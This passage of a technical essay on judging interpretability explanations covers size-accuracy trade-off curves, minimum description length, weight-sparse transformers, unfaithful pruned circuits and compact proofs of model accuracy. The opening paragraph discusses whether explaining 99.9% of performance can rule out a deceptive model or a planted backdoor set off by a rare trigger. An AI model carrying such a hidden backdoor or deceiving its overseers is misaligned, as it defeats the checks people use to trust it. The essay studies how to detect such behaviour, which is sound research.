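The critic accepted part of this reply and changed the claim from "isn't a good metric" to "isn't enough to get guarantees". The defenders accepted that the missing 0.1% could be the part that matters, or that someone could have planted a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a rare trigger sets off.

The reply is convincing about deception that requires frequent reasoning. It is much less convincing about a backdoor, which may do nothing on ordinary text except check for its trigger. The reply also relies on 99.9% being a demanding standard, and whether it is depends on the baseline. The small language model with all its components switched on already scores 99.9% when the baseline is uniform guessing, and that version is little more than the original weights written as a sum.

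## The trade-off curve between size and accuracy

An explanation that keeps all the components of the small language model is accurate but about as long as the weights. Naming only the components that matter at each position makes it much shorter but less accurate. Which explanation is better depends on how many extra bits of length we would accept to gain one bit of accuracy. To compare explanations without deciding this first, researchers plot each one's size against its loss and keep those that no other explanation beats on both. These points form the trade-off curve, or Pareto frontier, which shows the best accuracy that any known explanation reaches at each size.

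### Rate and distortion

Claude Shannon's rate-distortion theory deals with the same trade-off for messages that may contain errors. The rate-distortion function R(D) is the smallest number of bits per symbol with which any code can keep the average error at or below D. For tosses of a fair coin, with the share of wrong tosses as the error, R(D) = 1 − H(D), where H is the binary entropy function. A sender who may get 11% of the tosses wrong needs only half a bit per toss. Sending every second toss and having the receiver guess the rest also takes half a bit per toss, but gets 25% of all tosses wrong.

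R(D) is a limit over all possible codes, whereas the trade-off curve for a network contains only the explanations people have found, in the vocabulary they chose, and moves whenever someone finds a better one. R(D) is also always convex, because a sender can use a rough code for half of the symbols and an accurate code for the other half, and end up midway between the two. The network's curve need not be convex, because using a short explanation for half of the texts and a long one for the rest means sending both, which takes more bits than sending the long one alone.

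Dents in the curve affect which points a search can find. Ayonrinde and colleagues held the error at a fixed level and looked for the shortest description, a method that can find any point on the curve. Others minimise a weighted sum of size and error, which makes training easier but never finds the points inside a dent.

### The amount of data sets the exchange rate

Minimum description length is a weighted sum of this kind, and the amount of data determines the weight. If an explanation takes L bits and loses d bits per token compared with the original model, then for n tokens it adds

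L + n × d

bits to the message. Suppose one explanation takes 1 million bits and loses 0.45 bits per token, while another takes 10 million bits and loses 0.10. The longer one adds 9 million bits and saves 0.35 bits per token, so it needs 9,000,000 / 0.35, or about 26 million tokens, to make up the difference. The table also includes the small model's 24 original matrices, which take 453 million bits and lose nothing.

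| Tokens | Short explanation, million bits | Long explanation, million bits | Original matrices, million bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1.45 | 10.1 | 453 |
| 26 million | 12.7 | 12.6 | 453 |
| 1 billion | 451 | 110 | 453 |
| 10 billion | 4,501 | 1,010 | 453 |

Above about 4.4 billion tokens, the original matrices give the shortest message. The model was trained on 52 billion tokens, so a researcher who applied the principle to all the training data would reject both explanations and keep the network. Anyone who wants an explanation shorter than the network has to choose a smaller n, and in doing so decides how much detail to ignore.

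A third explanation, with 6 million bits and a loss of 0.30, lies above the straight line joining the short and long explanations on the plot. It beats the short one only above 33 million tokens and the long one only below 20 million, so it never gives the shortest message. It would still be the best choice for a reader limited to 6 million bits.

The calculation assumes that the sender transmits the explanation once, but a list of active components grows with the text. In the training loss that Bushnaq and colleagues used, the penalties on an average active component come to about 0.001 nats. Training therefore tends to keep a component if it improves the predictions by roughly that much at the positions where it is active. Naming the component takes 13.3 bits, so someone who only wanted to compress text would not name it to save about 0.0015 bits. Bushnaq and colleagues want to describe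 the computation, and for that purpose the data don't determine how much accuracy should justify each extra bit of description.

### Bends, slow gains and crossings

A sharp bend in the curve means one explanation is the best choice for a wide range of exchange rates. Suppose an explanation of 1 million bits leaves a loss of 0.45 bits per token, one of 2 million bits leaves 0.05, and one of 10 million bits leaves 0.04. The 2-million-bit explanation then gives the shortest message for anything from 2.5 million to 800 million tokens. One would expect such a bend if a few mechanisms accounted for most of the network's accuracy and the rest made small corrections.

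If the gains are slow and steady, no size stands out. For example, if each doubling of the length halves the remaining loss, the best length grows with the square root of the number of tokens, so a hundred times as much text needs an explanation ten times as long. One would expect such gradual gains from a network made of very many separate heuristics, each useful a little less often than the last.

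The choice of axes can make a steadily improving curve look like one that levels off. If each doubling of the explanation's size halves the loss, the curve falls steeply and then flattens on linear axes, but it is a straight line on logarithmic ones. Bushnaq complains that almost all papers on SAEs report the loss on a linear scale, which makes the final reductions look unimportant. A curve may also flatten because the method can't express anything that would lower the loss further, even though a method with a different vocabulary would keep improving.

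Two curves can also cross, when one method gives the better explanation at small sizes and the other at large sizes. Which method is better then depends on the size chosen or on the exchange rate between size and accuracy. To produce a single ranking, benchmarks often use the area under the curve, which averages accuracy over all sizes and so depends on how much weight each size gets. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (2025) ranks methods for finding circuits by scores of this kind.

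Suppose two methods recover the following shares of a model's performance:

| Share of connections kept | Method X | Method Y |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 80% | 40% |
| 10% | 85% | 95% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% |

If size is on a linear axis and straight lines join the points, X averages 92% and Y averages 95%, so Y scores higher. On a logarithmic axis, X averages 87.5% and Y averages 82.5%, so X scores higher. The linear axis gives 91% of the weight to circuits that keep more than a tenth of the network, which few people would call compact. The score also doesn't show where the two curves cross, which is the most useful thing to know when choosing between them.

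### Networks trained to have small circuits

The curves so far describe different explanations of one network. Changing the network can also make short explanations more accurate. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI did this in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), the work behind Leo Gao's claim that half a dozen channels and neurons can now explain some behaviours. They trained transformers on Python code with nearly all of the weights held at zero. After every training step, they kept only the largest entries in each weight matrix and set the rest to zero. They started with dense matrices and gradually lowered the share of weights they kept, down to about 1 in 1,000 in the sparsest models. Each neuron can then read from and write to only a few channels, so the model has little room to spread a concept over many of them.

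"Weight-Sparse Transformers Have Interpretable Circuits" uses 20 small handwritten tasks in which the model has to choose between two possible next tokens. In one, it closes a string with a single or a double quotation mark, depending on how the string began. In another, it has to remember whether a variable holds a set or a string. For each task, an optimizer searched for the smallest circuit that reached a loss of 0.15. A node is a single neuron, an attention channel, or one place where a layer reads from or writes to the residual stream. An edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes. The optimizer learned which nodes to keep by minimising the task loss and the circuit's size together, and every other node stayed frozen at its average value over the training text.

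Varying the target loss gave a curve of circuit size against task loss for each of two models, one sparse and one dense, that had the same loss on ordinary code. At any task loss, the sparse model's circuits had roughly a sixteenth as many edges as the dense model's. Removing only a circuit's nodes from the sparse model badly damaged its performance on the task, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

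The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 edges. One neuron in the first MLP responds to any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string, where that value determines which mark the model predicts.

The circuit for closing nested lists estimates the depth of nesting by averaging an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding text. This led the researchers to predict that a long list would dilute the signal and make the model close too few brackets. The full model made this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability. This is better evidence for the circuit than a low task loss, since the researchers had not used long lists to find it. But they interpreted only three circuits by hand, chosen for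 their apparent simplicity, and spent about a day on each.

Gao and colleagues drew a second curve to compare networks, plotting each model's loss on ordinary code against the average size of its circuits. With the total number of weights fixed, allowing fewer nonzero weights gives smaller circuits but a worse model. Making the model wider improves the trade-off along the whole curve. If the total number of weights grows while the number of nonzero weights stays the same, the circuits shrink and the model improves.

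Counting edges somewhat overstates that improvement, because it leaves out the bits needed to specify which weights are nonzero. When 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero, this takes about 11.4 bits per nonzero weight, in addition to the bits for its value. Doubling the total number of weights while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed adds another bit for each nonzero weight. At 16 bits per value, each doubling lengthens the description of the whole network by under 4%, which doesn't cancel the gain.

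The outward shift therefore seems real, but it concerns which networks one can build. It doesn't show that existing networks have shorter explanations than people thought. Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense models of similar ability, and the researchers could not yet scale them past tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping them interpretable. They tried to extend the method to existing models by training a sparse model alongside a dense one, with linear maps between their activations. When they changed the sparse model's "quote type" channel and mapped the change to the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to write a single quotation mark. A similar test on another task had a weaker effect.

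### Small circuits that misdescribe the network

*Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) repeated the experiment on two-layer models trained on simple children's stories. On two of three tasks, the sparse models again had smaller circuits than a dense model. On the third task, choosing between a full stop and a question mark, only two of the three sparse models had smaller circuits, and the difference was smaller.

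Drori then tested the pruning procedure on a nonsense task. The ordinary task was to complete "when leo ran to the beach," with "he" and the same sentence about Mia with "she". The nonsense task replaced "he" with "is" and "she" with "when". No model had learned to give these answers, yet pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that gave them more than 95% of the time. The ordinary task needed about 10 nodes for a similar loss.

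Counting bits makes this less surprising. If a model has 10,000 nodes, specifying which 30 to keep takes about 291 bits. The nonsense task involves only ten names, so a table of the right answers takes 10 bits, plus about 30 to name the two output words. The choice of nodes alone has more than enough capacity to encode the answers. The same is true of the ordinary task, where choosing 10 nodes takes 111 bits. On tasks this narrow, a small circuit with a low loss is weak evidence that the network computes its answers the way the circuit does.

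Other tests compared the pruned circuits with the full model directly. One attention head attended from the last word back to the name in the full model, but attended equally to every word in the pruned circuit. The circuit worked only because the remaining channels were nearly zero except on names. One node that was positive on male names in the full model became negative on female names after pruning.

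The clearest failure came from sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him". Every sentence used for pruning contained one male and one female name, so a circuit could choose the right pronoun by matching the gender of the first name or by taking the opposite gender to the second. On sentences with two names of the same gender, the full model was right 81% of the time, so it must have been using the first name. Drori ran the pruning 100 times from different starting points, and 77 runs reached the target loss. Many of those 77 produced circuits that used only the second name, and these almost always failed on the same-gender sentences.

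Drori concludes that researchers should not optimize only for the trade-off between circuit size and task loss. Replacing ablated nodes with zeros instead of averages improved that trade-off, so Drori adopted zeros early on, but later suspected that averages would have given more faithful circuits. A researcher who works on parameter decomposition replied that they had seen similar problems, probably because in a large network one can choose a set of nodes to ablate whose effects cancel to produce the right answer. The researcher suggested letting an adversary choose which of the discarded nodes to ablate, as Bushnaq and colleagues do with components.

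The criticism of the pruning procedure is convincing, but Drori says it has little bearing on whether sparse training is a good idea. It also weakens the sixteen-fold figure less than it might seem. Gao and colleagues checked three circuits by other means, and one correctly predicted a new failure of the full model. But only the ablation tests support the other circuits, and nobody has shown how large the gap between sparse and dense models is when the circuits must also be faithful.

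Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, later tested whether a short description can state when a single weight matters across ordinary text, without using circuits or tasks. They set one weight to zero, found the positions where the model's predictions changed most, and asked a language model to write up to 100 short Python functions that picked out such positions. To score each function, they zeroed the weight everywhere except where the function applied, and then only where it applied. A good function had to restore at least 75% of the lost performance in the first test and at most 25% in the second, and could apply to no more than half of all positions.

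| Model | Nonzero weights with a description that held up on new text |
|---|---|
| Sparse model of Gao and colleagues | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model | 1.5% |
| Pythia, 70 million parameters | 0.4% |

These rates come from the paper's strictest test, which scored each description on ten new samples of text. The abstract gives a higher range, 12–31%. Pruning can't explain the sparse models' advantage here, because the models weren't pruned. Yet about 85–90% of the nonzero weights in the sparse models had no description that passed. The descriptions also cover only when a weight matters, not what it does.

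### The unit that a curve counts

The circuit sizes above are all in nodes or edges, but methods that divide a network in different ways have no such common unit. Bushnaq and colleagues faced this problem when they compared their weight components with transcoders. A transcoder replaces an MLP layer. It takes the layer's input and predicts its output as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Each feature in a per-layer transcoder contributes to the output of one layer, while a feature in a cross-layer transcoder can contribute to the outputs of its own layer and all later ones.

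For the comparison, Bushnaq and colleagues replaced all four MLP layers of the small language model at once and measured how much the loss rose. They measured size in three ways: the number of active elements per module, the number of active elements that help reconstruct each MLP's output, and the total number of parameters in the active elements. A module is a single weight matrix for their method and one layer's dictionary for a transcoder.

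How much these counts differ follows from the model's dimensions. Suppose each method has 32 active elements per module:

| Method | Active elements per module | Active elements per MLP output | Numbers in all active elements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per-layer transcoder | 32 | 32 | 197,000 |
| Cross-layer transcoder | 32 | 80 on average | 344,000 |
| Weight components | 32 | 64 | 983,000 |

The three methods are equal in the first column. In the last column, the weight components are five times as large as the per-layer transcoder, because a component of an MLP matrix contains 3,840 numbers and a per-layer feature contains only 1,536. A cross-layer transcoder looks the largest by the second count because its features accumulate in the later layers. Someone could therefore favour one of these methods just by choosing the unit.

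The weight components had a lower loss at a given size under all three counts, but this advantage depended on how the transcoders had been trained. Transcoders usually learn to reproduce the activations of each layer, whereas the weight components had learned to reproduce the model's final predictions, which is much closer to what the comparison measured. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore trained new transcoders on the final predictions. Compared with these, the weight components no longer had a lower loss at every size.

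The outcome then depended on whether each transcoder received the original model's activations or activations that already contained the errors of the transcoders in earlier layers. The table gives the rise in loss for per-layer transcoders.

| Trained on | Tested on original activations | Tested on activations with errors |
|---|---|---|
| Original activations | 0.18 at best | 2.9–3.5 |
| Activations with errors | 1.6–2.2 | 0.32 at best |
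| Weight components, for comparison | 0.32–0.42 | 0.32–0.42 |

Transcoders did best under the conditions they were trained for and failed badly under the others. Bushnaq and colleagues infer that each transcoder had learned to compensate for errors the other transcoders made during training, rather than simply learning what its MLP does. The researchers' own components were stable across both tests, which they attribute to training with many random and adversarial ablations.

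Stability is a reasonable sign of faithfulness, and it supports their method better than the original curves do. But an explanation that has to run without the original model receives activations with errors. In that setting, the best transcoder and the best version of the weight components performed about equally well.

A cross-layer transcoder can also shorten its explanation by leaving out steps. Suppose feature A activates feature B in the next layer, and B then activates C. A cross-layer feature that detects A can write the effects of both B and C directly, so no feature for B has to be active. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates this in a toy model of logical operations whose true circuits are known. The transcoder replaced multi-step circuits with sums of one-step circuits that produced the same behaviour. On a plot of size against loss,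 the explanation that omits the step would look better than the correct one.

### Explaining a model at a chosen scale of loss

If every point on the curve is an explanation at some level of detail, a claim to have explained a network is incomplete unless that level is specified. Dmitry Vaintrob makes this point in *Dmitry's Koan*, where he writes that there is "only interpreting a neural network at a given scale of precision".

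He illustrates the point with two extremes. A table of which words tend to follow the previous two or three accounts for almost all of the drop in loss from random weights to an 80-billion-parameter model, but it predicts text worse than even very early language models. At the other extreme, a perfect account would have to include every accident of training. Leaving out whatever doesn't help on new text doesn't settle the matter, because memorising a passage of obscure fan fiction can help there too if it has been quoted online a few dozen times and so probably appears in both the training and test text.

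The exchange rate gives a way to decide such cases. Suppose a 50-token quotation occurs 30 times in 1.34 billion tokens, and memorising it saves 3 bits per token, or 4,500 bits in total. If the mechanism takes 1,000 bits to describe, it belongs in an explanation for the full 1.34 billion tokens. An explanation for 100 million tokens should leave it out, because it would save only about 340 bits.

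Vaintrob proposes making this kind of choice by degrading the model itself. A random walk through weights near the trained ones, like those used to estimate the local learning coefficient, can find settings with a chosen higher loss. He expects the walk to first destroy the mechanisms that take a lot of information relative to how much they reduce the loss. Researchers could then test whether a proposed mechanism survives at that loss, and whether an explanation accounts for everything the degraded model still does. He suggests the gap between the model's loss and that of a much stronger model as one natural size for the increase, since details that matter less than the model's own shortcomings are probably not worth explaining.

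The essay suggests experiments but reports none, and Vaintrob grants that loss may not be the best measure of precision. The procedure also assumes that mechanisms fade one at a time. If several parts of a network work only when all of them are accurate, noise could destroy an important mechanism along with the trivial ones. A scale set by average loss also removes rare behaviour, whether or not it is trivial. If the mechanism in the earlier example, which lowers the loss by 20 nats on one token in a million, takes 1,000 bits to describe, it is left out of any explanation for fewer than about 35 million tokens.

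Bushnaq and colleagues suggest making the explanation's level of detail adjustable while leaving the network unchanged. They would train their method to predict the level of detail at which each component starts to matter, instead of classifying it as important or unimportant. A reader could then start with a short, simplified description of a forward pass and add components until the description matched the original model's performance.

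The present method can trade accuracy for size only to a small extent. Raising the threshold for importance from 0 to 0.5 adds only 0.08 nats to the loss, a narrow part of the range a reader might want. In a decomposition trained to cover more of that range, each description would contain all the coarser ones, so moving to a finer level would never mean starting again with new parts, as it can when a larger SAE replaces a smaller one. This requirement may make some descriptions longer than necessary, since the best short description of a network might not be part of the best long one. In rate-distortion theory, a description of normally distributed data can be refined in stages without using extra bits, but this is not true for some other sources. Nobody has yet measured how much length the requirement would add to descriptions of a language model.

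## Proof length as a measure of explanation

A claim that a network answers correctly can always be backed up by running the network on every input. This account teaches less than any other about how the network works, even though none is more faithful to it. Ablation tests can't reject the account, because they remove the parts of a network that an explanation treats as unimportant, and this one treats every part as important. An evaluation has to penalize length to count against it.

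*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal et al., 2024) evaluates an explanation by turning it into a mathematical proof that the network reaches at least a certain accuracy. The explanation is good if the proof takes little computation to check and the guaranteed accuracy is close to the network's true accuracy.

In the 2025 AXRP episode *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability*, Daniel Filan asked Gross why he didn't simply use causal scrubbing. Gross answered that causal scrubbing gives the whole network a perfect score as an explanation of itself, and that counting nodes doesn't fix this, because a single node could run the whole network. Compressing the description instead has the same problem as it does for modular addition, because a short rule such as "it computes the maximum" can fit every output and leave out the mechanism.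 A proof has to establish that these particular weights compute the maximum, so in Gross's view it compresses the trace and not the network.

### From an explanation to a guarantee

A proof of this kind has two parts. The first is a program that reads a network's weights and outputs a number b. The second is an argument, written once, that b never exceeds the network's true accuracy, whatever the weights are. Running the program on a network therefore proves that the network's accuracy is at least b.

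The explanation helps in designing the program. If it implies that some part of the network hardly matters, the program can skip the exact computation of that part, provided it replaces the part's output with whatever value would hurt accuracy most. Gross and colleagues call this pessimal ablation.

The researchers measure a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations the program performs. They leave out the general argument, which is reasonable because it is short compared with a record of the operations. Even two million operations, at 32 bits each, fill 8 megabytes. They also leave out the time spent finding the proof. Tightness is b, the proven lower bound on accuracy, divided by the true accuracy.

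Some proofs require no understanding of the network. An empty proof guarantees an accuracy of at least 0%. The brute-force proof runs the network on every input and gives the exact accuracy. Running it on half of the inputs proves a lower bound of at most 50%. An explanation has to yield a better bound than these proofs do at the same length. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends this method for testing mechanistic explanations from any source, because it rewards accuracy and simplicity directly.

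### The largest of four numbers

Gross and colleagues trained 151 small transformers from different random starting points to output the largest of K numbers. In the main experiment, K is 4 and the numbers run from 0 to 63, so there are 64^4, or 16,777,216, possible inputs. Each model has one layer with one attention head, no MLP, and about 8,300 weights. Training used 384,000 random sequences, under 2.5% of the possible inputs, and the models reached an average accuracy of 99.92%.

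Each model's attention head reads from the last position and attends more to larger numbers, almost regardless of the last number. Each number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it. The head then copies whatever it attends to into the output. On the sequence 10, 40, 12, 39, about 77% of the attention goes to 40 and nearly all the rest to 39, so the model answers 40. Copying is unreliable for numbers below about 7, but only about 0.01% of sequences consist entirely of such small numbers.

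The order of the numbers hardly matters. When the researchers removed the part of the attention that depends on position, average accuracy went from 99.92% to 99.93%.

### How one proof avoids most of the inputs

The researchers wrote 102 proof strategies. One is brute force, one requires computation that grows with the cube of the number of possible values, and the other 100 combine tricks for making the computation grow more slowly than that. The cubic proof uses three facts about the mechanism.

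The first is that the model's output is a weighted average of each attended number's contribution, plus a direct contribution from the last number. If we multiply the right answer's lead over any rival by the total attention weight, each number adds a fixed amount to this scaled lead. Leaving position aside, the scaled lead of 40 on the sequence 10, 40, 12, 39 is therefore exactly halfway between its scaled leads on 10, 40, 10, 39 and on 12, 40, 12, 39. If the model is right on both of those, it must be right on the mixed sequence too.

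The program therefore has to check only sequences with at most three different values: the largest, the last and one other. Suppose the largest is 40, the last is 39, and two of the first three positions hold smaller numbers. The program makes one check for each of the 40 possible smaller numbers, with that number in both positions. If all 40 checks succeed, they cover 3 × 40 × 40 = 4,800 sequences, because the largest number can be in any of the first three positions and the other two can each hold any of the 40 smaller numbers. In total, the proof needs about 179,000 checks instead of 16.8 million.

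The second fact is that order hardly matters, so the program assumes the most harmful arrangement of the first three numbers instead of checking each one. With four numbers, this avoids checking at most six arrangements, but with 20 numbers it can avoid checking about 10^17.

The third is that the model's paths add up separately, so the program can compute five tables in advance, such as how strongly each possible last number attends to each other number. For each check, it then looks up a few entries and calculates how the attention divides among four positions.

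The proof requires little understanding of the model. Gross told Filan that the only insight needed is that the model gets the right answer by attending to a single number. The proof doesn't use the fact that attention increases with the size of the number.

### Shorter proofs and looser bounds

The table gives averages over the 151 models, with operation counts rounded to powers of 2. Here v is the number of possible values and d = 32 is the width of the residual stream.

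| Proof | Cost grows as | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | v^(K+1) × K × d | 2^47 | 99.92% |
| Cubic | v³ × K² | 2^25 | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | v² × (K² + d) | 2^21 | 70.2% |
| Sub-cubic, rank-one attention | v² × (K² + d) + v × d² | 2^22 | 67.5% |
| Same, with the cheapest error bound | v² × (K² + d) + v × d | 2^21 | 31.6% |

The brute-force figure looks too high. At two operations per weight at each position, a forward pass takes about 67,000 operations, so running all the inputs should take about 2^40. The cubic proof would still be some 30,000 times shorter. With the same number of operations as the cubic proof, brute force could check only about 500 inputs, which would guarantee an accuracy of 0.003% instead of 95.3%.

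The advantage grows with the number of inputs. Gross and colleagues applied the same strategies to models that find the largest of 5, 10 and 20 numbers, and the cubic proof guaranteed accuracies of at least 94.1%, 91.4% and 88.4%, in under two minutes. The researchers estimate that brute force on 20 numbers would take 2^70 times the computation used to train GPT-3.

A proof of less than cubic length cannot check every combination of largest, last and other number, so it must use the rest of the mechanism. A number four below the largest gets about 1/140 as much attention, so its exact value hardly matters. The program therefore groups all numbers at least a certain gap below the largest and assumes the worst case for the group. If a sequence contains a smaller number that is closer to the largest than this gap, the program counts the model as wrong on that sequence. In the model studied most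 closely, this applies to about 6.9% of sequences.

Much of the remaining loss comes from combining worst cases that can't occur together. Suppose one part of the network adds y to a score and another subtracts y, where y is between 0 and 10. The true total is always 0. But taking the worst case of each part separately gives 0 for the first and −10 for the second, for a lower bound of −10. The researchers reduce such errors by moving the average effect of y from one part to the other before looking for worst cases. The sub-cubic proof guarantees 70.2% with this trick and 34.9% without it.

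The last two proofs in the table also replace the attention table with a rank-one matrix and a bound on the error, which saves no operations at this size. The researchers could not find an efficient way to verify the copying step without multiplying out its matrices, and that step still takes most of the computation. They link this to the fact that they know the model copies numbers but not how its matrices do it.

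### Unexplained dimensionality

To test whether shorter proofs contain more understanding, Gross and colleagues needed a measure of understanding that doesn't use proof length. They define a proof's unexplained dimensionality as the number of free parameters needed to describe the model's behaviour fully, assuming that the structure the proof relies on is correct. A part that the proof treats as a black box contributes one parameter for every output number at every possible input. For example, a black box with 64 possible inputs that returns two numbers for each contributes 128 parameters.

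Brute force treats the whole model as a black box with 64^4 inputs and 64 output scores, which gives 2^30 dimensions. The cubic proof treats only its five tables as black boxes. Three have 64 × 64 entries and two have 64 × 4, for a total of 12,800 dimensions, which rounds to the 2^14 in the paper. The sub-cubic proofs have about 2^12 or 2^13 dimensions.

Across the strategies, proofs with more unexplained dimensions were longer, a correlation the researchers call suggestive. The correlation is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a program has to compute every entry of an unexplained table. The two quantities would therefore rise together even if neither had much to do with understanding. The relationship also disappears among the shortest proofs. The rank-one proof listed in the table leaves about half as many dimensions unexplained as the ordinary sub-cubic proof, but takes about twice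 as many operations.

A better test compares models while keeping the proof strategy fixed. The rank-one description of attention fits some of the 151 models better than others, and the proofs gave tighter bounds for the models it fits better. For the strategy with the clearest trend, the fit explained 41% of the variation in tightness. Proof length hardly changes in this comparison, so the difference in tightness comes from how faithful the explanation is.

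When all strategies are pooled, however, proofs that use more understanding tend to have looser bounds. The researchers attribute this to compression, since a shorter proof ignores more of the model, and whatever it ignores has to be assumed harmful. A low bound therefore doesn't show on its own that an explanation is wrong. It has to be compared with bounds from other proofs of similar length.

### Small errors that compound

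The rank-one description of attention is very accurate. The component it keeps is about 620 times as strong as the next one, and what remains after removing the main structure looks like random noise. Even so, a proof has to show that this noise never adds up to enough to change the answer.

The product of four matrices determines the attention scores. In one model, Gross and colleagues removed the main structure from each matrix and asked how much the product of the four remainders could change the difference between two scores. The right-hand column compares that change with the effect of increasing a number by one, which changes its score by about 7.

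| Way of bounding the error | Largest possible error | Equivalent change in the number |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply all four matrices and look | 1.85 | 0.3 |
| Multiply some and bound the rest | 7.94 | 1.1 |
| Multiply the largest stretch of each matrix | 43 | 6 |
| Bound each matrix in turn, without multiplying | 97 | 14 |
| Multiply the overall sizes of the matrices | 2,732 | 390 |

The true error is too small to matter in most sequences, but the last bound allows an error large enough to outweigh any difference between numbers from 0 to 63. Each low-compute method assumes that every matrix amplifies exactly the part of the noise that the previous matrix made largest. That doesn't happen in the real model, but nobody has a short explanation of why. Replacing partial multiplication with the usable bound on attention that takes the least compute reduces the guaranteed accuracy from 67.5% to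 31.6%.

For a network this small, one can just multiply the matrices. Gross told Filan that in a larger network with nonlinearities between the matrices, the same calculation amounts to doing all the forward passes. The paper speculates that there is often no short, human-interpretable explanation of why such errors stay small.

Gross suggests two ways around this. The first is to fine-tune the network to remove noise that has no function. This doesn't work for noise from circuits that are useful on other inputs, since removing the noise would damage those circuits. For that noise, he suggests rearranging the network so that directions that happen to be nearly at right angles become so by design, in a pattern that a proof can check with little computation.

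### Whether the worst case asks too much

A researcher could know that attention picks the largest number and the head copies it, and still be unable to prove that the noise is harmless. Most people would say the researcher understands the model. Gross accepts much of this and compares the problem to explaining how a person grows. A biologist would describe the processes of growth, but a proof would also have to show that no molecule in the body acts as a poison.

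He distinguishes explaining how a network could compute the answer from explaining how these particular weights compute it. The first kind of explanation is usually easy to verify. He told Filan that in the work on largest numbers and on group operations, essentially all of the proof's length deals with error terms. Proof length therefore depends mainly on how hard it is to show that the network matches the explanation, and only slightly on how long the explanation is. A one-sentence explanation and a one-page explanation could have proofs of nearly the same length.

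The requirement of certainty also makes understanding necessary. The compute used for the cubic proof would be enough to run a model on about 500 random inputs. If the model got them all right, as one with 99.92% accuracy usually would, one could be 95% confident that its accuracy was above 99.4%. This bound is tighter than the proof's 95.3%, and finding it requires no knowledge of the mechanism. If evidence of this kind counted, random testing would score better than every explanation in the experiment.

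Gross has two reasons to want certainty anyway. First, random tests miss rare failures. A proof divides the inputs into cases, so one can give more weight to a rare, dangerous case without changing the strategy, though the bound may become much worse. Second, he wants a target for automated interpretability that an AI system can't satisfy by cheating. When a language model labels the neurons of another model, it's hard to judge how much the labels explain, but a computer can check a proof and grade it by its length and bound.

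He would still like to see a weaker version that uses proofs for the structured parts of a network and random sampling for the noise. This seems the more promising direction for measuring explanations, as long as the sampling stays inside the network, because sampling whole inputs would again allow random testing.

Gross says existing mechanistic interpretability is "horrible" when judged strictly by compact proofs. He is much more positive about it as a way of discovering structure, and he thinks the strict judgment applies to a different goal, knowing for certain that a network will never do something.

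### Modular addition, groups and language models

Two follow-up papers that Gross described to Filan deal with harder arithmetic. "Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes", by Yip, Agrawal, Chan and Gross, explains the MLP in a network that adds numbers on a clock. Each neuron acts like one of the boxes whose total area approximates the area under a curve. The curve repeats as one goes round the clock, so shifting the starting point doesn't change the area. Choosing a different output amounts to such a shift, so a proof can treat all outputs alike and only has to show once that the area is positive.

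For that part of the network, the number of operations required fell from roughly the number of weights times the number of inputs to roughly their sum. With 50,000 weights and 9,409 inputs (the pairs of numbers below 97), for example, that would be about 59,000 instead of 470 million. Gross regards this as close to ideal, since any check must read each weight and each input once. The bounds were still loose. The boxes overestimate the area in some places and underestimate it in others, and the researchers didn't understand why these errors cancel as well as they do.

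In the second paper, Wu, Jaburi, Drori and Gross extend the work to group operations, a family that includes modular addition. They describe idealized weights that give the right answer because of a symmetry, then bound how far the real weights differ from them. They bound matrix errors with the same methods used for the models that find the largest number, which suggests that the tedious part of a proof may be reusable even when the mechanism is new.

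These tasks all have exact rules, and their symmetries come from the mathematics. Gross expects language to have looser symmetries, for example because a model treats synonyms alike. At the time of the interview, he was advising a four-week-old project that used crosscoders on small language models. A crosscoder is an SAE trained on the activations of all layers at once, so one feature can describe what happens throughout the network.

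A proof based on a crosscoder would run each feature, rather than each input, through the network, then check how much pairs of features interfere with each other. The interference check takes about as many forward passes as the square of the number of features. With 10,000 features that is 100 million passes, so the proof could save work only on a dataset with more than 100 million inputs. Gross conceded that the method might not save any work over brute force, and that the bounds would almost certainly be vacuous, meaning too low to be useful.

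The project therefore planned to skip the full proof and use only the sizes of the interactions. A crosscoder could reconstruct every activation perfectly and still leave out how its features combine at the nonlinearities. Reconstruction error wouldn't reveal this gap, but attempting a proof would, because the proof requires a bound on those interactions.

Gross expected that the most compact proof for a large model as deployed would be to run it on every input and merge a few nearly identical cases, such as the same word with different capitalization. He saw no fundamental obstacle to compact proofs for high-stakes uses where developers are willing to retrain a model to make it provable. As with the weight-sparse transformers, a short proof about the retrained model would not be evidence that the original has one.

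## Short for whom: human readers and limited computation

A computer can check a compact proof that no person could follow, and other short descriptions can be just as unreadable. For example, gzip compresses a file by replacing repeated strings with pointers to earlier occurrences and giving common symbols shorter codewords. The file keeps all its information, but a person who wants one sentence from the middle has to decode much of what comes before it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, regard explanations as compressions, but they doubt that a zip file gives more understanding than the original. In their view, only compressions that help someone understand are explanations, and counting bits can't show which ones do.

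### The cost of relating parts to concepts

*From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, a workshop paper by Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), accounts for the reader by splitting the length of an explanation in two. Representation complexity is the number of bits needed to describe a network's parts and the wiring between them. Interpretation complexity is the number of bits needed to state what those parts mean in terms the reader already knows.

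They calculate the first measure for a small classifier that takes 64 numbers as input and identifies which of two animals is shown and which of two colours it has. Each weight counts as 8 bits, and each part or wire in the diagram counts as 16.

| Layout | Wiring, bits | Weights, bits | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One matrix from all inputs to all answers | 48 | 2,048 | 2,096 |
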